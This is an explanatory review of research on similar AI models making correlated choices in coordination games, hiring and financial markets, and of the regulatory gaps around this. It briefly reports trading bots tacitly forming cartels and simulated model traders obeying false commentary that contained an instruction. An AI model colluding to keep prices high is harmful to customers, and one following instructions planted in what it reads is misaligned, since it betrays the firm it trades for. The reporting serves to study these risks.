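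Copies of o3 began with a rule to avoid their neighbours' colours. After some rounds of switching back and forth, they added a rule to wait one round and see whether a neighbour would solve the problem. In one game with five agents, three kept their colours while two switched, and the group reached the best possible result a round later.

Waiting would not help if every copy waited at once. But the agents had different identification numbers, and each wrote its own notes. Either difference, or randomness in the model's answers, could have led some to wait while others moved.

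On the two smaller rings, o3 scored only slightly higher than random choice. Its main advantage was keeping a good arrangement once it found one. With o3, the number of matching pairs rose in at most about 1 percent of steps, compared with 13 to 33 percent for random choice. The simple program came closer to the best result than o3 did on every ring, though it was less stable. Parsaee and colleagues did not test human players.

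A model may be able to use such a strategy without being able to discover it. The smaller o3-mini failed to escape the loop in the triangle on its own, but it succeeded in two of three attempts when the researchers gave it notes from a successful o3 run.

In a small extra test, GPT-5.1 found a more reliable rule. When all the agents keep choosing the same colour, the one with the smallest identification number switches and the others stay, so every agent can tell who should switch. If all three agents in the triangle are red and follow the rule, one turns blue and the group reaches its best result in a single round.

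## Similar models in markets and hiring: simulations and field data

Firms that delegate hiring or trading to similar models may make the same choices, as copies of one model do in games that reward differing. But the games omit much that matters in practice. Real firms give their models different data and instructions, and they rarely tell a model whether matching a competitor is beneficial. Most evidence from real markets and employers also concerns older algorithms or people using chatbots, not language models that act for rival firms.

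### How a better algorithm can make hiring worse

An algorithm that is more accurate than human judgement can still lower the quality of hiring if competing firms share it. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved this for two firms that each hire one person from the same pool.

Each of two firms ranks the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that both firms can use. The human evaluators rank independently, but the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

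Suppose there are three candidates, one excellent and two equally ordinary. The table shows how often each method ranks the excellent candidate first, second and third.

| Method | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human evaluator | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| Algorithm | 63% | 25% | 12% |

If both firms use the algorithm, one of them hires the excellent candidate unless the algorithm ranks her last, so they succeed 88 percent of the time. If both use human evaluators, the firm that hires first succeeds 60 percent of the time. When it fails, it takes an ordinary candidate, and the other firm gets another chance with a fresh ranking. That firm succeeds if its evaluator put the excellent candidate first, or put her second behind the ordinary candidate who has just gone:

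0.60 + 0.40 × (0.60 + 0.25/2) = 0.89

The firms do slightly better overall when both use the less accurate method, but neither wants to be the only one using it. Each cell below gives Firm 1's chance of hiring the excellent candidate, followed by Firm 2's, averaged over which firm hires first.

| | Firm 2: human | Firm 2: algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1: human** | 44.5%, 44.5% | 43.4%, 46.6% |
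| **Firm 1: algorithm** | 46.6%, 43.4% | 44.0%, 44.0% |

The firms face a prisoner's dilemma in which each does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it and end up slightly worse off than if neither had.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however accurate the human evaluators are, some more accurate algorithm has this effect if two conditions hold. First, when two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list must be better on average than the next one down. Also, the firm that hires second must do better when its rival uses a less accurate ranking.

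The proof starts with an algorithm as accurate as the human evaluators. A firm whose rival uses this algorithm prefers its own evaluator, because an independent ranking gives it another chance to find a good candidate. As the algorithm improves, the firm eventually does equally well with either. But it would do better with its own evaluator if the rival also used one. Both firms are therefore worse off sharing an algorithm of this accuracy than using their own evaluators. The same is true of a very slightly better algorithm, even though both firms strictly prefer to adopt it.

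The result does not apply to every algorithm. In the example, an algorithm that ranked the excellent candidate last less than 11 percent of the time would beat two human evaluators even if both firms used it. The losses may also be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on how much quality a hiring market can lose when firms share advice, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in that market. It leaves the question open for other models of monoculture.

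### Two hiring agents that read the same document

Ballestero and colleagues give a numerical example of a divergence game between two hiring agents. In the example, 1,000 applicants, half of them highly productive, all apply to two firms with 250 jobs each. Each firm's AI agent has only enough attention to read either the CVs or the cover letters. The two documents are equally informative, each giving a score of 1 for a highly productive applicant and 0 for anyone else, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

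If both agents read the CVs, they see the same scores and make offers to the same 500 people. The cut-off is 0.5, and 69 percent of the highly productive applicants and 31 percent of the others exceed it. The firms hire about 346 highly productive people and 154 others.

If one agent reads the CVs and the other the letters, fewer applicants get two offers. Each firm can then fill its jobs with about 313 offers, so it can raise its cut-off to about 1.05. A highly productive applicant has a 48 percent chance of passing each screen, so a 73 percent chance of passing at least one (1 − 0.52²). Other applicants have a 27 percent chance of passing at least one. The firms now hire about 364 highly productive people and 136 others.

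| | Firm B reads CVs | Firm B reads letters |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A reads CVs** | 69%, 69% | 73%, 73% |
| **Firm A reads letters** | 73%, 73% | 69%, 69% |

If all copies of a model always read the CVs, they would get 69 percent. If each chose a document at random, they would read the same one half the time and average 71 percent. To reach 73 percent every time, they would need different roles or instructions.

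The stakes in this example are modest, at fewer than 20 extra good hires per 1,000 applicants. The loss comes from the information that neither agent reads, rather than from similarity itself. If both agents could read both documents and average the scores, they would still make offers to the same people, but 76 percent of them would be highly productive. A firm worried about monoculture may therefore gain more by giving its agent better information than by making it differ from a competitor's.

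### Errors that more traders cannot cancel

In a market, traders' mistakes can offset one another, but not if all the traders make the same ones. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) studies this by dividing each trade into two parts. If a share is worth $120 and costs $100, part of a trader's order responds to the $20 gap and pushes the price towards the true value. The rest reflects other influences, such as recent price trends, analysts' opinions and the model's own tendencies.

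Suppose that this remainder has variance σ² for each trader and that any two traders' remainders have correlation ρ. The average over N traders then has variance:

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The formula comes from adding N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ², then dividing by N². Adding traders shrinks (1 − ρ)σ²/N towards zero but doesn't change ρσ², which Ross and colleagues call a risk floor. They estimated the variance for a single model at 0.021 and the floor at 0.010, which gives the following values.

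| Number of models | Variance with the measured correlation | Variance if models were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0210 | 0.0210 |
| 2 | 0.0155 | 0.0105 |
| 8 | 0.0114 | 0.0026 |
| 100 | 0.0101 | 0.0002 |

The estimates come from seven models that each responded to 64 trading scenarios. The scenarios varied the gap between price and value, the recent trend, the volatility and the analysts' views. The researchers averaged each model's five answers per scenario and removed the part that the gap explained. They then correlated what was left for all 21 pairs of models.

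Pairs of more capable models had more strongly correlated remainders. Average capability and whether the models shared a developer together explained 48 or 58 percent of the variation in this correlation across pairs, depending on the benchmark. Sharing a developer made no statistically significant difference.

This evidence is only suggestive. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are not independent observations. Less capable models may answer more erratically, which would lower their correlations even if they leaned the same way on average. The remainder is also not all error, since two good models that both respond sensibly to a price trend or an analyst's view will have correlated remainders.

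Ross and colleagues also conclude that using models from more companies does not address the main cause of correlation. But their panel contained only pairs of different models, so it cannot show how much a market would gain by replacing copies of one model with a mixture. That gain was large in the open-question experiment, since two different models matched only 8 percent of the time when the game rewarded different answers.

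### A simulated market with sound and false information

Correlated trading can help a market if the traders are right. Ross and colleagues simulated the market for a single asset over 100 rounds. The asset's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 in round 33 and fell to 90 in round 66. Some traders were language models, which saw an imperfect estimate of the true value. The others bought and sold at random. After each round, the price rose or fell in proportion to the difference between purchases and sales.

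With each of the three models tested, prices followed the true value more closely as models replaced random traders. The table shows the results when every trader used the same model.

| Model | Order size per unit of gap between price and value | Remaining pricing error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 1.51 | 1.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | 1.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | 2.10 |

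The model that traded most aggressively left the smallest pricing error. Sonnet, the most capable of the three on general benchmarks, left the largest because it traded cautiously. Acting alike did no harm here because each correct trade helped correct the price. In the minority game, by contrast, a stronger model lost its advantage once too many players used it.

The researchers then gave every trader eight comments in each round. In one version, the comments were generic and conflicting, and the models still priced the asset better than random traders did. In the other, all eight comments said that the estimate of the true value was 25 to 30 percent too high and told the traders to use a lower figure.

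The false commentary reversed the benefit. When the true value rose from 100 to 120, a trader who believed the comments would have valued the asset below 100 and sold when it should have bought. With only language models trading, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with only random traders. The share of orders that pushed the price in the right direction fell from 100 to 68 percent for Gemini, 54 percent for Haiku and 42 percent for Sonnet.

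Much of this effect may come from the models obeying the commentary, which included an instruction. Each simulated market contained only one family of models, and the researchers ran each setting just three times. They did not test markets with a mixture of models, with human traders, or with different false commentary for each trader. The experiment therefore provides better evidence about the danger of a shared false source than about the danger of similar models.

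### Repeated rejections by one hiring vendor

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), the largest field study of monoculture in hiring, examines algorithms that are not language models. It uses records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants for other firms. The records cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

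Applicants played online games that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained an algorithm to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. On average, the algorithm did not recommend 42 percent of applicants. The researchers count these applicants as rejected because employers were unlikely to consider them further.

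Of the people who applied to four positions, 10 percent received no recommendation, compared with 4 percent of those who applied to ten. The researchers compared these rates with what would happen if each position kept its rejection rate but judged a different, randomly chosen person. The actual rates were higher for every number of applications.

The result for four applications is much more reliable than the one for ten, because more than 35,000 people applied to exactly four positions and only 522 applied to exactly ten. The 4 percent in the group with ten applications is about 21 people. In addition, 84 percent of applicants applied only once, so they could not have been rejected repeatedly in the data.

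Several features of the system could make rejections cluster. In 42 cases, positions at different companies used the same algorithm, although few people applied to more than one of these companies. More often, different algorithms used the same game results, because pymetrics stored an applicant's results and reused them for 330 days, so one bad performance could affect every application the person made in that period.

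Rejections would also cluster if some applicants were less suitable for most jobs, even if employers judged them independently. Suppose half the applicants face a 20 percent chance of rejection at each employer and the other half face a 64 percent chance. The average is 42 percent, as in the pymetrics data. About 8 percent of people who apply to four employers would be rejected by all four, compared with 3 percent if all applicants were equally strong. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of applicants' quality, so they could not separate this explanation from monoculture.

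They tried to support their comparison with an earlier experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. Repeated rejections were about as common as they would be if employers decided independently. With two applications, for example, neither employer replied in 58.2 percent of cases, compared with an expected 57.7 percent. But the experimenters had deliberately made the résumés equally appealing, which removed the differences in quality that would make real rejections cluster.

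Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics score 939 applicants with 495 of its algorithms, and every applicant received at least 52 recommendations. When the researchers limited the choice to jobs that similar applicants had sought, a person needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected by all of them below 0.1 percent, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

### Trading while ChatGPT is down

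ChatGPT outages provide a natural experiment on how a shared chatbot affects a market. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) examines 21 full outages during US stock market hours in 2023 and 2024. It compares trading in 2,340 stocks during each outage with trading at the same time of day over the previous five trading days.

| Measure | Difference during outages |
|---|---|
| Trading volume of retail investors | −5.6% |
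| Price movement explained by one pattern across the market | 11.4%, compared with 17.0% normally |
| Price movement explained by one pattern within an industry | 14.1%, compared with 20.8% normally |
| Market-wide volatility | −27.5% |
| Volatility specific to one company | −12.1% |
| Gap between buying and selling prices | −2.5% |

When retail investors (individuals who trade for themselves) could not use ChatGPT, they traded less, stock prices moved together less, and measures of disagreement between investors rose. The study concludes that ChatGPT makes investors' beliefs more alike and turns mistakes that would otherwise cancel out into a risk for the whole market.

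The study also tested whether investors were acting together on good information, which should move prices permanently, or overreacting together, in which case the price change should fade. When ChatGPT was working, heavy selling by retail investors predicted further price falls over the next few minutes and a recovery after three to five days. This pattern weakened or disappeared during outages. Prices showed no such reversal after heavy buying, so the evidence of overreaction applies only to selling.

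He had no records of what investors asked ChatGPT or of trades by individual accounts, so the study cannot show that people who received the same answer made the same trade. Lower volatility during outages could also mean that fewer investors were acting on real information, since earlier research suggests that chatbots help some people make better-informed trades. He found similar effects on trading activity after excluding days with company news or major economic announcements, but the results come from only 21 outages.

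According to Ballestero and colleagues, Cao, Wang and Yang found field evidence that access to generative AI led to monoculture in cryptocurrency markets. They describe their 2026 paper, *When AI Fails*, as a natural experiment.

Outages can reveal only the influence of models that people would otherwise be using during them. *AIDA* (2026) combines a register of 5,868 AI outages with records of automated trading on Ethereum, a blockchain. Outages slowed the release of new trading programs, but programs already running kept trading as before. If several traders had used the same model to write similar programs, those programs would still behave alike during an outage, and a comparison like He's would miss the model's influence.

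Laboratory results on herding suggest the opposite. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated classic experiments in which investors choose between following their own information and following the crowd. Language models relied on their own information more than people had, which could mean fewer price bubbles. The models did follow the crowd when that was the best strategy and the researchers had explicitly told them to maximise profit.

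These findings are compatible with He's. The model agents in the laboratory each had different private information, while people who consult the same chatbot may all receive similar advice. Investors who share an adviser in this way can make the same choices without following the crowd.

### How alike models' judgements are

Other studies compare models' answers directly, without a market or a game. *Bias in AI and HR Recruiting Decisions*, a 2026 paper by Houser, Wang and Rao, is the closest of these to real hiring. Ballestero and colleagues report that language models in this study agreed with one another more than human resources professionals did when evaluating CVs. This is primary monoculture, because the models were not rewarded for differing. The result is consistent with the assumption that firms with similar models would overlook similar applicants, but it does not show whether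 the models could give different answers if rewarded for doing so.

Shared mistakes matter more than agreement on correct answers, which is harmless. In 2025, Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. According to Ross and colleagues, the models agreed on about 60 percent of incorrect answers, partly because of shared architectures. If two models erred independently on a four-option question and each wrong answer was equally likely, they would choose the same one only a third of the time. A firm that uses one model to check another's work would therefore catch fewer errors than it might expect.

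In the 2025 paper *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues found that models also give similar responses to open-ended requests, but this evidence relies on similarity scores, which have the weakness described earlier.

According to Ballestero and colleagues, *Agentic Interactions*, a 2025 study of bargaining by Imas, Lee and Misra, found no evidence that interactions conducted through AI were more homogeneous than those between people. The bargainers were buyers and sellers with conflicting interests. Their positions gave them different information and goals, much as public roles do in the games. Many business dealings have this structure, so the collisions between copies of a model with identical prompts may be a poor guide to them.

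Gorecki and Hardt, in *Monoculture or Multiplicity: Which Is It?*, also from 2025, question how uniform models are. Multiplicity means that equally accurate models can disagree about particular people. An applicant whom one model rejects then has a real chance with another, but which model an employer uses is a matter of luck for the applicant. Monoculture and multiplicity can both be partly true, since models may share many errors and still disagree often enough that few people are rejected everywhere.

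### Crowding and price coordination

Similar models can cause harm by failing to differ or by matching too well. These problems affect different people and call for different remedies.

| | Failing to differ | Matching too well |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Employers overlook the same good applicants, or investors all sell at once | Competing shops keep prices high without an agreement |
| Who loses | The firms themselves, along with applicants or other investors | Customers |
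| Effect of models that respond better to rewards | Less harm | Possibly more harm |

A model that could reliably diverge from others when rewarded for it would help employers find overlooked applicants. The same sensitivity to rewards could help sellers find a profitable common price. Ballestero and colleagues therefore argue that adding more models to a market is not enough to remove the risk of monoculture, because models can become more or less alike depending on their incentives.

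The high matching rates in coordination games do not by themselves show that models would keep prices high. In those games, nobody gains by switching away from the common answer. A shop that charges the same high price as its competitor can usually win customers by lowering its price, so high prices last only if both shops expect to lose money later if they undercut. If many prices could last this way, a focal point may help the shops settle on one.

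Trading programs can also stop competing without an explicit agreement. Fortune (2025) describes a Wharton study in which trading bots all adopted cautious strategies and, in effect, formed cartels. They continued because they all made money and none took advantage of the others. The bots did not need sophisticated reasoning to reach this result, so a test of a model's reasoning might not reveal the risk.

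### What regulators have done

Officials have warned about both problems. Ballestero and colleagues quote a May 2026 speech by Daniel Glad, an acting official in the antitrust division of the US Department of Justice. Glad said a company could not call its oversight of AI mature "if no one is asking whether the tool facilitates coordination with competitors". That puts responsibility on the company using the tool, even if another company built it.

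The warning about crowding dates back to at least July 2023, when Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, said in a speech that AI could make markets more fragile if many investors received the same signal from one model or data provider. Gensler has since left the agency, so his speech may not reflect its current position. The study by He lists similar warnings about herding from the International Monetary Fund, the Bank of England and the European Securities and Markets Authority, among others.

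Current rules do not fully address these concerns. US bank regulators replaced their main guidance on model risk in April 2026. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, report that the new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are novel and changing quickly. In Europe, the securities authority holds trading firms fully responsible for algorithms they buy from others, and extends its expectations about governance and explanation to AI. Each firm must therefore answer for its own system, but even if every system passes inspection, a market can still become fragile when they all react alike.

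Hiring rules have a similar gap. The European Union's AI Act treats hiring systems as high-risk by default, and New York City requires bias audits. But if many employers reject the same person, the audits would not necessarily reveal it and US discrimination law would not necessarily cover it, unless the rejections are also linked to race, sex or another protected characteristic.

Official guidance for the New York audits allows a vendor to pool data from several employers. Bommasani and colleagues show that pooling can hide disparities in individual positions. Across all pymetrics positions, the recommendation rates for different racial groups met the usual US standard, under which each group's rate should be at least four fifths of the highest. But in about 11 percent of individual positions, the rate for Black applicants fell short by a statistically significant margin. The researchers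 recommend that regulators examine each position and monitor how many employers depend on the same vendor.

### What nobody has measured in the field

None of these field studies measures how often language models acting for competing firms make the same choice when choosing differently would benefit the firms. He observed stock prices and trades but not the advice behind them. Bommasani and colleagues observed the decisions themselves, but an older kind of algorithm made them. In *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, an article about their study, they note that companies are now building hiring tools with language models and agents, and that much of the technology's impact remains unclear.

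The gap is just as wide in finance. Ren and colleagues reviewed research on language models that trade, including some that trade with real money. None of the studies applied standard measures of herding to live trading by such agents or recorded coordination between firms in a live market. None kept all the records needed to reconstruct a single decision, such as the exact version of the model, its inputs and whether a person approved the order.

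Researchers also cannot yet separate primary from strategic monoculture outside the laboratory. They would need to observe the same models before and after the reward for matching or differing changed, while the models' information stayed the same. A new rule that limited how many firms could profit from one trade might make this possible, but only if the firms recorded which model made each decision.

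Another obstacle in hiring is that employers learn how well people perform only after hiring them. Ordinary records therefore cannot show whether applicants rejected by several models would have done the job well. To find out, employers would have to interview or hire a random sample of those applicants.
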